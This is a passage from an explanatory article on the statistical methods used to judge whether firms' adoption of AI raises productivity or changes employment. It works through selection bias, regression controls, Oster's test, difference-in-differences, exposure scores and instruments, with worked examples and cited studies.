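| Value added per worker (average) | €64,000 | €68,000 | €92,000 |
| Age in years (average) | 24 | 24 | 21 |
| Employ IT specialists | 16% | 23% | 59% |
| Train other staff in IT | 18% | 25% | 40% |
| Have fast broadband | 12% | 19% | 36% |

These firms already used AI in 2018, so AI may have caused some of the gaps. Czarnitzki and colleagues instead relate AI use among German firms to the same firms' characteristics in the previous period. Firms that did research continuously were 15 percentage points more likely to use AI than similar firms that did none, and firms that did it occasionally were 11 points more likely. These differences are large, given that 12% of German firms used AI in 2023.

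The gaps are even wider among the US public companies in *How Organizations Use AI*. In 2024 the median ChatGPT Enterprise customer had revenue of $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, while the median non-customer had $210 million and 424. Median research spending was $113 million for customers and $10 million for non-customers. Because some customers had already signed up by then, the researchers also used data from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Firms that had accumulated more spending per employee by 2021 on administration and marketing, on research or on software were more likely to become customers later. The links with administration and marketing and with software were no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded technology and other research-heavy industries.

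At least one of these differences, firm size, seems to come from selection alone. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Acemoglu and Census Bureau economists that followed American firms' employment over time. The study concluded that large firms were more likely to adopt AI, and that AI had not made them large. Adoption also varies with management practices. In a 2021 survey of US factories, those that set targets and monitored progress systematically were more likely to use AI, while those with structured rules for bonuses and reassigning staff were less likely.

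Owners' education and experience, finance, innovation, industry and location, as measured in the 2018 Annual Business Survey, together account for less than a quarter of the variation in AI use across firms. Some of the remaining variation may be luck, which doesn't bias comparisons between adopters and non-adopters. But some may come from differences that do, such as having an ambitious chief executive who would have raised sales with or without AI.

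The differences between adopters and other firms also depend on the technology. In *Decoding AI*, Calvino and Fontanelli (2026) find that larger French firms were much more likely to use AI that analyses numerical data or images, but that size made little or no difference to the use of language tools. Correcting for firm size may therefore remove less selection bias from a study of chatbots in 2026 than it did from studies of machine learning in 2018.

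### Bias in either direction

Thriving firms have the cash and management time to experiment with AI. In the Census Bureau's first AI supplement, from the winter of 2023–24, 48% of AI users expected above-average or excellent performance over the next six months, compared with 31% of other businesses. The shares expecting to add staff were 29% and 16%. Some of this optimism may be due to AI, but firms that were already doing well would give the same answers.

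Other firms adopt AI because they are struggling. Among firms that used AI in the 2019 Annual Business Survey, 54% said they wanted to automate tasks, and a firm under pressure to cut its wage bill has more reason than most to automate. German firms with unfilled vacancies for highly skilled staff are more likely to adopt AI, according to research that Czarnitzki and colleagues review. A firm that turns work away because it lacks engineers would probably have grown slowly without AI, so comparing it with a fully staffed rival would make AI look worse than it is.

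Business closures can also distort the comparison. Dinlersoz and colleagues report that American start-ups whose founders mentioned AI when registering the business have higher revenue and pay higher average wages than other start-ups, but are also more likely to close. A dataset limited to firms still trading at the end of the study would miss many of these failures.

### Computers and pencils

Labour economists faced the same problem in the 1990s. Alan Krueger estimated in 1993 that American workers who used a computer at work earned 10% to 15% more than otherwise similar workers. Many readers took the difference as the return to computer skills.

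John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke tested that reading in 1997, in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, with large German surveys that recorded which tools people used at work. The wage premium for computer users in Germany was about the same as in the United States. But the same method also produced large premiums for workers who used calculators, telephones or pencils, and for those who worked sitting down. Nearly everyone can use a pencil, so employers have no reason to pay extra for it. Pencil users earned more because they tended to work in better-paid occupations and to have abilities the surveys did not record.

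This shows that the method would have found a premium even if computers were useless. The premium alone is therefore weak evidence of a benefit, though there may still have been one.

In the French regression with the fullest set of controls, firms with fast broadband produced about 15% more per worker than otherwise similar firms, while firms that used AI produced about 3% more. Fast broadband may help a firm somewhat, but few people would attribute the full 15% to it. It is probably more common among modern, well-equipped firms in prosperous places, and the same may be true of AI use.

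### Comparing like with like

Regression controls and matching are both meant to compare adopters with similar firms. Suppose the only relevant difference among 1,000 firms is whether they are digitally advanced, and AI adds €2,000 to output per worker at every firm that uses it.

| | Adopters | Other firms | Output per worker without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced firms | 100 | 100 | €80,000 |
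| Less advanced firms | 100 | 700 | €60,000 |

Adopters average €72,000 per worker and other firms €62,500, a raw gap of €9,500. Within each row the gap is €2,000, which is the true effect. The raw gap overstates the effect because half the adopters are advanced, compared with only an eighth of the other firms.

A regression does the same job with an equation:

output per worker = a + b × AI use + c × advanced + unexplained remainder

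Here AI use and "advanced" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The coefficient c captures the €20,000 advantage of advanced firms, so b measures the gap between adopters and other firms of the same kind. With more controls, b measures the gap between adopters and other firms of the same size, age, industry and so on. The regression usually also assumes that each control shifts the outcome by a fixed amount, whatever the values of the others.

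Matching drops that assumption by pairing each adopter with one or more similar non-adopters and averaging the differences. Exact pairs become impossible when there are many characteristics to match on, so researchers either match on each firm's estimated probability of adopting or sort firms into broad bands. Fontanelli and colleagues (2025) use such bands for French firms and find that AI use is associated with more volatile productivity growth, but only among firms that buy AI. The volatility is lower at buyers with a larger share of IT engineers and technicians.

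Both methods need comparable firms that did not adopt AI. The 2026 Census supplement found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services used AI, which leaves plenty of non-adopters for comparison. If the share reached 95%, the few remaining non-adopters would probably have unusual reasons for not using it.

Neither method can adjust for differences that are not in the data. If adopters in both rows of the example also had better managers, worth €3,000 per worker, the comparison within rows would give €5,000. Controlling for a firm's past level of productivity also does not remove differences in growth rates, such as those among Ramp's customers before adoption. One way to address unobserved differences is to use an instrument, as Dirk Czarnitzki and co-authors did in a 2023 study of German firms.

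Controls can also worsen the attenuation caused by errors in recording adoption. Controls such as firm size and industry predict AI use, so they remove some of its real variation but none of the random recording errors. Error therefore makes up a larger share of the remaining variation, and the estimate shrinks further towards zero.

### Controls that AI itself has changed

Adding controls does not always improve a comparison. Suppose a lottery gives AI to 100 of 200 firms, so there is no selection, and AI has no effect on output. In each group, half the firms are strong and produce €80,000 per worker, and half are weak and produce €60,000. Both groups average €70,000, so the simple comparison correctly shows no effect.

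Suppose strong firms always employ IT specialists, while weak firms hire them only if they have to run an AI system. A researcher who controls for specialists then compares adopters and non-adopters that employ them. All 100 adopters do, and their output averages €70,000 per worker. Among non-adopters, only the 50 strong firms do, and they average €80,000. The control alone makes AI falsely appear to cut output by €10,000 per worker.

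Such a control can also hide a real benefit. If AI helps a firm partly by prompting it to train its staff, holding training constant removes that part of the effect from the estimate.

The safest controls therefore date from before adoption. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) uses 2022 registers for Danish firms' size and workforce, and surveys from 2023 and 2024 for their AI use. This helps, although a firm that reported AI use in 2023 may have started before 2022. The paper's index of how digital a firm is comes from the AI survey, so adoption could already have influenced it.

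### Estimating what the controls miss

When an estimate barely moves after they add controls, researchers often argue that unobserved differences probably matter little too. In *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability* (2019), Emily Oster showed that this argument is sound only if the controls explain a good deal of the outcome, because adding irrelevant controls would also leave the estimate almost unchanged.

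Oster's test uses the estimate before controls (b₀) and after them (b₁), together with R², the share of the variation in the outcome that each regression explains (R₀ and R₁). In its simplest, approximate form:

adjusted effect = b₁ − δ × (b₀ − b₁) × (Rmax − R₁) ÷ (R₁ − R₀)

Rmax is the R² that the regression would reach if it controlled for every relevant difference between firms. δ (delta) measures how strongly unobserved differences are related to adoption, compared with the observed ones. At δ = 1, both are equally related to adoption. The formula thus takes how much the observed controls changed the estimate, per unit of variation they explained, and applies that rate to the variation still unexplained.

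Suppose AI users are 10% more productive before controls, with an R² of 0.10, and 6% more productive after them, with an R² of 0.40. Oster suggests setting Rmax at 1.3 times R₁, which is 0.52 here, because about 90% of the results from randomised experiments that the paper examined would pass the test at that level. With δ = 1:

adjusted effect = 6 − (10 − 6) × (0.52 − 0.40) ÷ (0.40 − 0.10) = 4.4%

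Unobserved differences would have to be 3.75 times as important as the observed ones to reduce the effect to zero. But this result depends heavily on Rmax, the share of variation in the outcome that a complete set of controls could explain. If Rmax were 1, the adjusted effect would be −2%. The test also assumes that unobserved differences bias the estimate in the same direction as the observed ones, which may not be true when some firms adopt AI because they are struggling.

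### French firms that build AI and firms that buy it

Calvino and Fontanelli apply several of these methods to the 2018 data, with value added per worker in 2019 as the outcome. The basic regression controls for size, age, industry and region. The fuller one adds IT specialists, staff training, fast broadband, other business software, and the firm's productivity in 2011, or in its first year if founded later. They chose 2011 because French firms were very unlikely to be using AI by then.

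| Productivity advantage over other firms | Basic controls | Fuller controls |
|---|---|---|
| All AI users | 4.8% | 2.7% (not significant) |
| Buyers | 4.6% (not significant) | 2.2% (not significant) |
| Developers | 13.3% | 11.2% |

They conclude that productive, highly digital firms are more likely to adopt AI, which explains most of the productivity advantage of AI users as a whole, but that developing AI does raise productivity. Their figures allow a rough version of Oster's test. With δ = 1 and Rmax at 1.3 times R₁, the developers' advantage is still about 9%, while the advantage for all users falls to about 1%. With δ = 1 and Rmax at 1, the developers' advantage is still about 2%, while the advantage for all users falls below zero.

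The evidence that developers gain from AI is good by the standards of this literature, but it has weaknesses. The margin of error for developers runs from just above zero to about 23%, and the one for buyers runs from about −4% to +8%, so the data do not firmly establish that developers gain more than buyers. Some of the fuller controls date from 2018, when the firms already used AI. Buying AI may lead a firm to train its staff, as 21% of AI users in the first Census supplement did, so controlling for training could hide part of the benefit. This can't be the main reason for the buyers' result, though, because that result was not significant even with basic controls.

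To account for unobserved differences between firms, Calvino and Fontanelli also estimate two equations together, one for which firms develop AI and one for productivity, and test whether their unexplained parts are correlated. This works best with a variable that makes AI development more likely but doesn't affect productivity in any other way. They use the share of IT workers in the firm's industry in 2011. In the version without controls for skills and digital equipment, joint estimation raises the estimated productivity gain from developing AI from 17% to 36%. The correlation is negative, so firms with unobserved advantages were less likely to develop AI, and selection had lowered the original estimate.

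A gain of 36% from the AI of 2018 is hard to believe. Industries with many IT workers may have become more productive for other reasons, as Calvino and Fontanelli acknowledge. With the controls, the estimate is about 18% and significant only at the 10% level, and the correlation is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

AI developers may be more productive because they use AI or because they sell it. Firms that only develop AI are more likely to be sellers, and their productivity advantage of about 6% is not significant. Firms that both develop and buy AI are 16% more productive than non-users, while firms that only buy it are about as productive as non-users. This supports the view that the gains come from use, although it is based on the 1.7% of firms that do both.

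The French survey predates generative AI, but later evidence also shows a weak average result and stronger results in some groups. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a euro-area study that found no significant overall difference in productivity between users and non-users. Within technology sectors, however, adopters were more likely than non-adopters to report higher productivity.

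### Breadth of use and performance

Results from the 2026 Census supplement are more favourable. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, regressions show a robust positive correlation between a firm's commercial performance and the breadth of its AI use, whether breadth is measured by the number of business functions that use AI, the number of tasks in which workers use it, or investment in deploying it.

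Selection can produce a pattern in which performance rises with the amount of AI firms use, just as it can produce a gap between users and non-users. Firms choose how widely to use AI, whereas doctors choose the dose in a drug trial. Pulito and colleagues find that size and digital maturity predict how many technologies Danish adopters use, as well as whether they adopt at all. Firms that were already doing well would therefore tend to be the broadest users even if AI did nothing for them.

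The survey also asks about AI use and performance on the same form, so a respondent who feels confident about the business may rate its performance highly and report more uses of AI. Jarmin reports in Census slides that adopters generally perform better, but adds the warning "Difficult to attribute".

The correlation suggests that the firms using AI most broadly are generally not in trouble, but it cannot show how well they would have done with less AI. The Bureau could get closer to an answer by linking each business's replies over its year in the sample. If the broad users already rated their performance higher in the summer of 2025 and the gap has not grown since, selection would be the likelier explanation.

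## Comparing firms before and after adoption

Regression controls and matching adjust only for differences that researchers have recorded. Researchers can adjust for some unrecorded differences by using data on the same firms before and after adoption. If a firm's unrecorded advantages stay constant and affect its results equally in both periods, they cancel out when researchers calculate the change. Difference-in-differences relies on this when comparing the change in adopters' outcomes with the change in other firms' outcomes over the same period.

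### Two firms and two years

Suppose firm A buys AI in January 2025 and firm B does not.

| Employees at year end | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 100 | 112 | +12 (12%) |
| Firm B | 50 | 54 | +4 (8%) |

If A had grown by 8%, as B did, it would have reached 108 employees. The estimated effect of AI is therefore 12% − 8% = 4 percentage points of growth, or four employees. The estimate compares growth rates, so it doesn't matter that A was twice as large to begin with.

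In numbers of people, though, A added 12 and B added 4, so the estimated effect is eight people instead of four. Which estimate is right depends on whether, without adoption, A would have matched B's percentage growth or its number of new staff. Economists who study firms of different sizes usually compare percentage growth, by taking the logarithm of headcount.

Either way, the estimate relies on the parallel-trends assumption:

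E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | D = 1] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | D = 0]

Difference-in-differences assumes that adopters and comparison firms would have changed by the same amount without AI. Adopters can be bigger, richer or better managed under this assumption, but they can't be on a faster growth path. In the earlier invented example of 200 well-run adopters, the method would still estimate that AI added 4 percentage points to sales growth instead of the true 1, because those firms would have grown faster even without AI.

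### Looking at the months before adoption

Researchers can't observe how adopters would have grown without AI, but they can check whether adopters were already growing faster than other firms. An event study compares the two groups in each month before and after adoption, using the month just before adoption as the baseline. Suppose adopters' headcount relative to other firms' was 3% below the baseline a year before adoption and 3% above it a year after. If it rose steadily over those two years, AI probably had no effect on headcount. If the groups had instead moved together until adoption and then separated, an effect of AI would be more likely.

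Similar trends among adopters and non-adopters before adoption are reassuring but do not rule out bias. If a new chief executive buys AI and opens three offices in the same month, neither change would appear in the earlier data. In a small study, the estimates may also be too imprecise to detect an existing difference in trends.

### When firms adopt at different dates

Firms adopt AI in different months, and for a long time economists handled this with a two-way fixed-effects regression:

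outcome of firm i in year t = firm effect + year effect + b × (1 if firm i has adopted by year t) + remainder

The firm effect absorbs each firm's lasting characteristics, and the year effect absorbs whatever happens to all firms at once. With two periods, b is therefore the effect of AI. With more periods, b can differ from that effect if early adopters' gains are still growing when later firms adopt.

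In the next example, both firms would have stayed at 100 employees without AI. AI raises a firm's employment to 102 in the year of adoption and to 106 the year after.

| Employees | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early firm, adopts in 2024 | 100 | 102 | 106 |
| Late firm, adopts in 2025 | 100 | 100 | 102 |

For these data, b is the average of two comparisons. In 2024 the early firm gained two employees and the late firm gained none, which correctly gives +2. In 2025 the late firm gained two employees, but the early firm, which is now its control, gained four, which gives −2. The regression therefore estimates an effect of zero, although AI created jobs at both firms. If the early firm had gained no more employees in 2025, that year's comparison would also have given +2. Adding firms that never adopt reduces the error but does not remove it.

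Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna offered a remedy in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018), which a journal published in 2021. They group firms by the date g on which they adopt and estimate a separate effect for each group at each later date t:

ATT(g, t) = E[Y_t(g) − Y_t(0) | G = g]

ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated", which is the effect on adopters. Y_t(g) is a firm's outcome at date t if it adopts at date g, Y_t(0) is its outcome at t if it has not adopted, and G is its actual adoption date. The estimate is an ordinary difference-in-differences:

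ATT(g, t) = average change from g − 1 to t among firms that adopted at g − average change over the same period among firms that had not adopted by t

The method never uses a firm that already has AI as a control. If the example includes a third firm, with 100 employees throughout and no AI, the method gives ATT(2024, 2024) = 2, ATT(2024, 2025) = 6 and ATT(2025, 2025) = 2. Averaging these effects by time since adoption produces an event study, with an effect of 2 in the first year and 6 in the second. Without the third firm, a researcher could not estimate the effect of 6, because every firm would be using AI by 2025.

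The method still requires parallel trends, and it assumes that firms do not react before they adopt, as the survey *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) points out. A firm that freezes hiring in March because it plans to buy AI in September violates the second assumption.

### Headcount at Ramp's customers

Kharazian and colleagues apply this method to 21,559 US firms, observed monthly from January 2021 to February 2026. The headcount data come from Revelio Labs, which compiles them from online professional profiles. Under the rule of $100 in AI spending for three consecutive months, 15,926 firms never adopted AI. The 5,633 adopters include 3,969 light spenders, who averaged $2.78 per employee a month, and 1,664 heavy spenders, who averaged $33.67.

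Adopters were different before they adopted:

| | Never adopters | Adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Median headcount growth over the previous year | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| Backed by venture capital | 9.5% | 34.0% |
| In information, finance or professional services | 25.9% | 54.2% |
| Average salary | $93,847 | $110,346 |

Adopters were already growing faster than never adopters, so never adopters cannot serve as a comparison group. Kharazian and colleagues instead use not-yet adopters, firms that adopted after the month in question. They compare heavy spenders only with future heavy spenders and light spenders only with future light spenders, and they adjust for sector.

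The test for parallel trends counts how many of the 11 months from the twelfth to the second before adoption have a headcount gap between the two groups that differs significantly from the gap in the month just before adoption.

| Comparison | Effect on headcount, average of first 24 months | Months that fail the test |
|---|---|---|
| Light spenders and not-yet adopters | −0.6% (not significant) | 0 of 11 |
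| Light spenders and never adopters | +6.5% | 11 of 11 |
| Heavy spenders and not-yet adopters | +10.2% | 3 of 11 |
| Heavy spenders and never adopters | +12.6% | 8 of 11 |

The estimated effect of light AI spending depends on the comparison group. Spending a few dollars per employee appears to raise headcount by 6.5% when adopters are compared with firms that never adopt, but the effect disappears when they are compared with firms that were about to make the same purchase.

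### Did AI cause the hiring?

The heavy spenders' 10.2% is harder to interpret because three of the 11 tests for parallel trends failed. If their trends had been parallel, an average of about 0.5 tests would have failed by chance. The three failures are a warning but not decisive, because all 11 tests share a base month and tend to fail together.

The estimated effect also grows quickly, from 2% after three months to 7% after six, 21% after a year, 32% after 18 months and about 57% after two years. Heavy spenders averaged 27 employees before adoption, so a 57% increase is about 15 extra people. The average effect of 10.2% is much lower, probably because firms that adopted recently contribute only their first few months.

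The 57% figure is based on few firms. The analysis includes an adopter only if the data cover its first three months of AI spending, so the last adopters started in December 2025, and no not-yet adopters remain for comparison from then on. A firm with a 24-month estimate must therefore have adopted by November 2023. This means the figure compares companies that bought AI heavily within about a year of ChatGPT's release with companies that waited at least two years longer, and the two groups may well differ in more than their use of AI.

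A more basic problem is that firms may buy AI because they are about to expand. Suppose a start-up raises $10 million in March, buys AI coding tools in April and triples its staff over two years. Its headcount was flat before adoption, so it passes a test for growth before adoption, and a before-and-after comparison attributes the hiring to AI. Comparing it with firms that adopt later does not help if those firms also raise their money later. A third of adopters are backed by venture capital, so this is probably common.

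The intensity measure may add slightly to the problem because it divides early AI spending by headcount before adoption. If a ten-person firm immediately hires five people and buys 15 subscriptions at $20 each, its measured spending is $30 per employee instead of $20, so quick hiring can make a light spender look like a heavy one. This can explain only a small part of the result, since the estimated effect is just 2% after three months.

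The sector results are no more conclusive. The gain is statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software companies. Heavy spenders there grew 13.4%, and no month fails the test. But that sector's estimate has a margin of error more than two and a half times as wide as the one for all heavy spenders, and imprecise estimates rarely fail this kind of test.

Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed a better check than counting failures in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (2023). They ask how far trends would have to diverge after adoption to overturn the result, using the divergence before adoption as the yardstick. Suppose that before adoption the gap between heavy spenders and not-yet adopters never changed by more than 0.5 points in a month. (This figure is invented.) If the gap could widen after adoption by up to M times that amount each month,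 then by month six, which is seven months after the base month, it could have reached:

largest possible bias = 7 × 0.5 × M = 3.5 × M points

The estimated effect at that point is about 7%, so M = 2 would be enough to reduce it to zero. The full method also allows for sampling error, which lowers the threshold. Whether a threshold of 2 is reassuring depends on the firms. An established manufacturer is unlikely to start diverging twice as fast as in its worst previous month, but a start-up with new funding could easily do so.

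The study is therefore good evidence that heavy AI spending has not been associated with shrinking headcount at these firms, but much weaker evidence that AI caused them to grow. It also excludes any month in which a firm has fewer than five employees or spends less than $5,000 through Ramp, so some failing companies drop out of the data.

### Exposure scores and ChatGPT's release

Other researchers avoid relying on firms' adoption decisions. They treat OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the same start date for everyone and compare jobs that AI could affect a lot with jobs it could affect less. To sort the jobs, they use an exposure score, which estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do, whether or not any firm uses it.

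The most common score comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. In their main version, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is roughly the average of its tasks' scores.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, apply these scores to records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. They divide occupations into five equal groups by exposure and track employment in each at firms present throughout the period. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose 10% in the other three, a 19% fall in the exposed groups relative to the others.

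Workers over 30 show no comparable gap, which is evidence against a shock that hit exposed occupations regardless of age. The gap among young workers comes mainly from less hiring, not more departures. Overall employment in the most exposed group still grew 4%, compared with 6% for all workers in the sample. Economists at the Federal Reserve also judge the effects on the labour market to be small and somewhat mixed so far (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*).

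Firms do not choose their occupations' exposure scores in response to AI, so this design avoids the bias that arises when start-ups buy AI as they expand. But it counts an exposed job as affected even if the employer has never used AI. ADP's firm identifiers are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not add a measure of adoption. Their estimates also include the effects of anything else that changed exposed jobs differently from other jobs after 2022.

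Parallel trends clearly failed before late 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, because office work held up better during the pandemic. This relative employment has since fallen about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped in late 2022, when relative employment was back at its earlier level, but the decline continued for more than three years after that. Their argument is fair, but a series that rose 13 points and fell back without generative AI is a weak baseline, even allowing for how unusual the pandemic was.

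National data show a smaller gap. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell 13 points relative to the least exposed in the ADP sample, but only 2 points, a statistically insignificant difference, in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's household survey. The two estimates are similar for professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points) and differ most in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs gained in the survey. Changes to the survey's weights explain part of the discrepancy. The finding is therefore strongest for private white-collar industries, and 19% is probably too high for the whole economy.

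### Firms that advertise for AI integrators

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) searched almost 200 million US job adverts for generative-AI terms and used a language model to pick out those seeking an "integrator", someone who would build the technology into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 of their 281,111 firms had posted at least one such advert. These firms averaged 546 employees, while the others averaged 108.

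The economists first compare adopters with other firms before and after ChatGPT's release. Junior employment moved in parallel in the two groups from 2015 to 2022, then fell about 9% at adopters relative to other firms within six quarters. Senior employment showed no such break. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits both equally, also gives a fall of about 9%.

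They then use Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, treating the date of each firm's first integrator advert as its adoption date. The estimates are flat for the eight quarters before adoption. Junior employment begins to fall about two quarters after adoption and is 8% lower after eight quarters.

The timing in these two analyses is hard to reconcile. In the comparison around ChatGPT's release, junior employment starts falling in early 2023, when most of the eventual adopters had not yet posted an integrator advert. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. If so, firms that adopted in late 2024 should show a decline before adoption, but the event study finds none. Either the event study is too imprecise to detect the early decline, or something other than AI caused part of that decline.

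Their results also appear to contradict those for Ramp's customers, where entry-level headcount rose 12% at heavy spenders. The outcome data cannot explain the difference, because both studies use Revelio's records and define juniors as the bottom two of its seven seniority levels. The results for light spenders, however, are compatible with a decline that reaches 8% only at the end of two years. Entry-level headcount at these firms was 1.7% lower on average over that period, with a margin of about 3.5 points either way.

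The two studies' estimates differ clearly only for heavy spenders, and the heavy spenders in each study are different kinds of company. A 27-person software start-up may use AI to build more products and hire people to sell them, while a 546-person firm may use it for work it used to give to graduates. Both estimates could therefore be right about the firms they cover, although neither study rules out selection.

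### Interest rates, the technology bust and remote work

The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that this explains the weak market for young workers better than AI does. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) summarises their argument that people who don't yet have a job suffer most when firms stop hiring and fewer workers quit. The timing supports their argument, since the first declines came when few firms used generative AI and the models were still weak.

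In February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied that the decline starts later once they control for shocks to each firm, and that it had reached about 16% by October 2025 (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Their August revision weakens this reply somewhat, because the firm-level estimates, though still in the same direction, change noticeably depending on how the data are processed. The headline figure is now the simple 19% gap.

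They also controlled for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, which changed the gap between the most and least exposed occupations only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. But the sensitivity measure uses rate changes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. Their strongest evidence against an interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%.

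Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates seven months before ChatGPT's release, which helps to separate the effects of the two. Economists writing in ProMarket found little evidence that ChatGPT's release explains the fall in Swedish job adverts. Other Swedish research, reviewed by Hosseini and Lichtinger, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI fell about 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. Both results can hold if higher interest rates reduced hiring in general while AI changed whom firms hired.

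Heavy hiring by technology companies during the pandemic, followed by cutbacks, is a poor alternative to AI as an explanation for this pattern. Removing computer occupations from the ADP data leaves the estimate essentially unchanged, and removing technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. Hosseini and Lichtinger's result also holds in comparisons within industries.

Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation, because new recruits may learn less when their colleagues are at home, and remote jobs are often exposed to AI. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, gives it as an example of how exposed jobs can decline for other reasons. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. In the ADP data, a similar control reduces the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Brynjolfsson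 and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found a link with AI, so the disagreement probably comes from differences in the data.

Remote work and AI may be difficult to separate in any dataset. Schubert estimates that a 10-point rise in the remote share of a firm's job adverts in 2021–2022 raised the share mentioning generative AI by 0.4 points in 2023–2024. Firms that went remote were therefore more likely to adopt AI later, so comparing adopters with other firms partly means comparing remote employers with the rest.

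Education makes the most difference of the controls. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap in the ADP data, to 9.1 points, and also controlling for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8.0 points, which is no longer statistically significant. If graduates who studied during the pandemic were less well prepared, the estimate without the education control includes the effects of school and university closures. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the control removes part of AI's effect. The data can't separate these explanations, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations.

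### Exposure scores that disagree

Some exposure scores estimate what AI could do, and others use chat records to find what people do with it. Kharazian and colleagues cite Anthropic research that found language models could in theory help with 94% of computing and mathematical tasks, but usage data showed meaningful use in only 33%.

The payroll result does not seem to depend on the choice of score. With each of five alternative scores, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group fell by 10% to 13% from its November 2022 level. The choice matters more in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag compared unemployment there using five scores and found significant differences with only two, both small. The survey covers about 65,000 households, too few to follow young workers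 in a single occupation, so weak results are not surprising.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues get their sharpest result by using records of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly work alongside it. Young workers' employment fell about 10 points more for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) of the first kind of use, and showed no significant link with the second. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. But the conversations date from 2025 and later, after firms had had more than two years to reorganise. If employers had already stopped hiring juniors for some tasks and given them to Claude, this measure of use would partly reflect the change it is supposed to predict.

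## Instruments, natural experiments and randomised trials

A firm that was growing no faster than its rivals before it bought AI may still have bought it because it was about to expand. Researchers can avoid this problem if something outside the firm changed its use of AI, such as a government lottery for AI subscriptions, a regulator's sudden block on a chatbot, or random assignment in an experiment. Economists call such an outside influence an instrument if it affects the outcome only through the firm's use of AI.

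### Dividing one gap by another

Suppose a government offers free AI subscriptions to 500 of 1,000 firms, which it picks by lottery. Each half contains the same mix of firms:

| Kind of firm | Number in each half | Growth without AI | Added by AI | Uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 50 | 5% | 4 points | always |
| Persuadable | 100 | 3% | 2 points | only if it wins the lottery |
| Uninterested | 350 | 2% | unknown | never |

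The lottery winners grow by 3.3% on average and the losers by 2.9%. Among the winners 30% use AI, against 10% of the losers. Dividing the first gap by the second gives the effect of AI:

effect of AI = gap in the outcome ÷ gap in adoption = (3.3 − 2.9) ÷ (0.30 − 0.10) = 2 points

Keen and uninterested firms behave the same way whether they win or lose, so they add nothing to either gap. The 0.4 points come entirely from the persuadable firms. These make up a fifth of each half, so dividing 0.4 by 0.2 gives the gain per persuadable firm.

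Comparing all adopters with all other firms would give a gap of 4.9 points, because keen firms grow fast anyway. The instrument removes this selection bias, but it also leaves out the keen firms' gain of 4 points, so its estimate of 2 points is below the true average effect on adopters of 3 points. Economists call this estimate a local average treatment effect, meaning the effect on firms whose adoption the instrument changed. A different instrument could change adoption at different firms and correctly give a different estimate.

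For the calculation to work, the instrument must change adoption, must not put any firm off AI, and must be unrelated to how firms would have performed anyway. It must also have no effect on performance except through AI. A lottery satisfies most of these conditions by design, but not necessarily the last. Suppose each winner also gets a visit from a consultant, whose advice adds 0.1 points to its growth. The gap in growth becomes 0.5 points and the estimate rises from 2 to 2.5:

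error in the estimate = direct effect of the instrument ÷ its effect on adoption = 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5 points

If the lottery had raised adoption by only 2 percentage points, the same advice would have added 5 points to the estimate. A small side effect therefore causes a large bias when an instrument barely changes adoption.

### Universities that train AI specialists

Babina and colleagues found that US listed companies outside the technology sector grew faster between 2010 and 2018 if the AI-skilled share of their staff rose more. To check whether growth had caused the AI hiring, they looked for firms that could hire AI specialists more easily than others. Their instrument is the share of a firm's scientists and engineers in 2010 who had graduated from universities strong in AI, defined as the top 5% by number of AI researchers in 2005–2009. Firms tend to keep recruiting from the same universities,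 and commercial interest in AI only took off around 2012, so a firm with the right recruiting links in 2010 had them largely by luck.

The estimates below are for a rise of one standard deviation in the AI-skilled share.

| Change from 2010 to 2018, in logarithms | Ordinary regression | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.195 | 0.317 |
| Employment | 0.181 | 0.330 |
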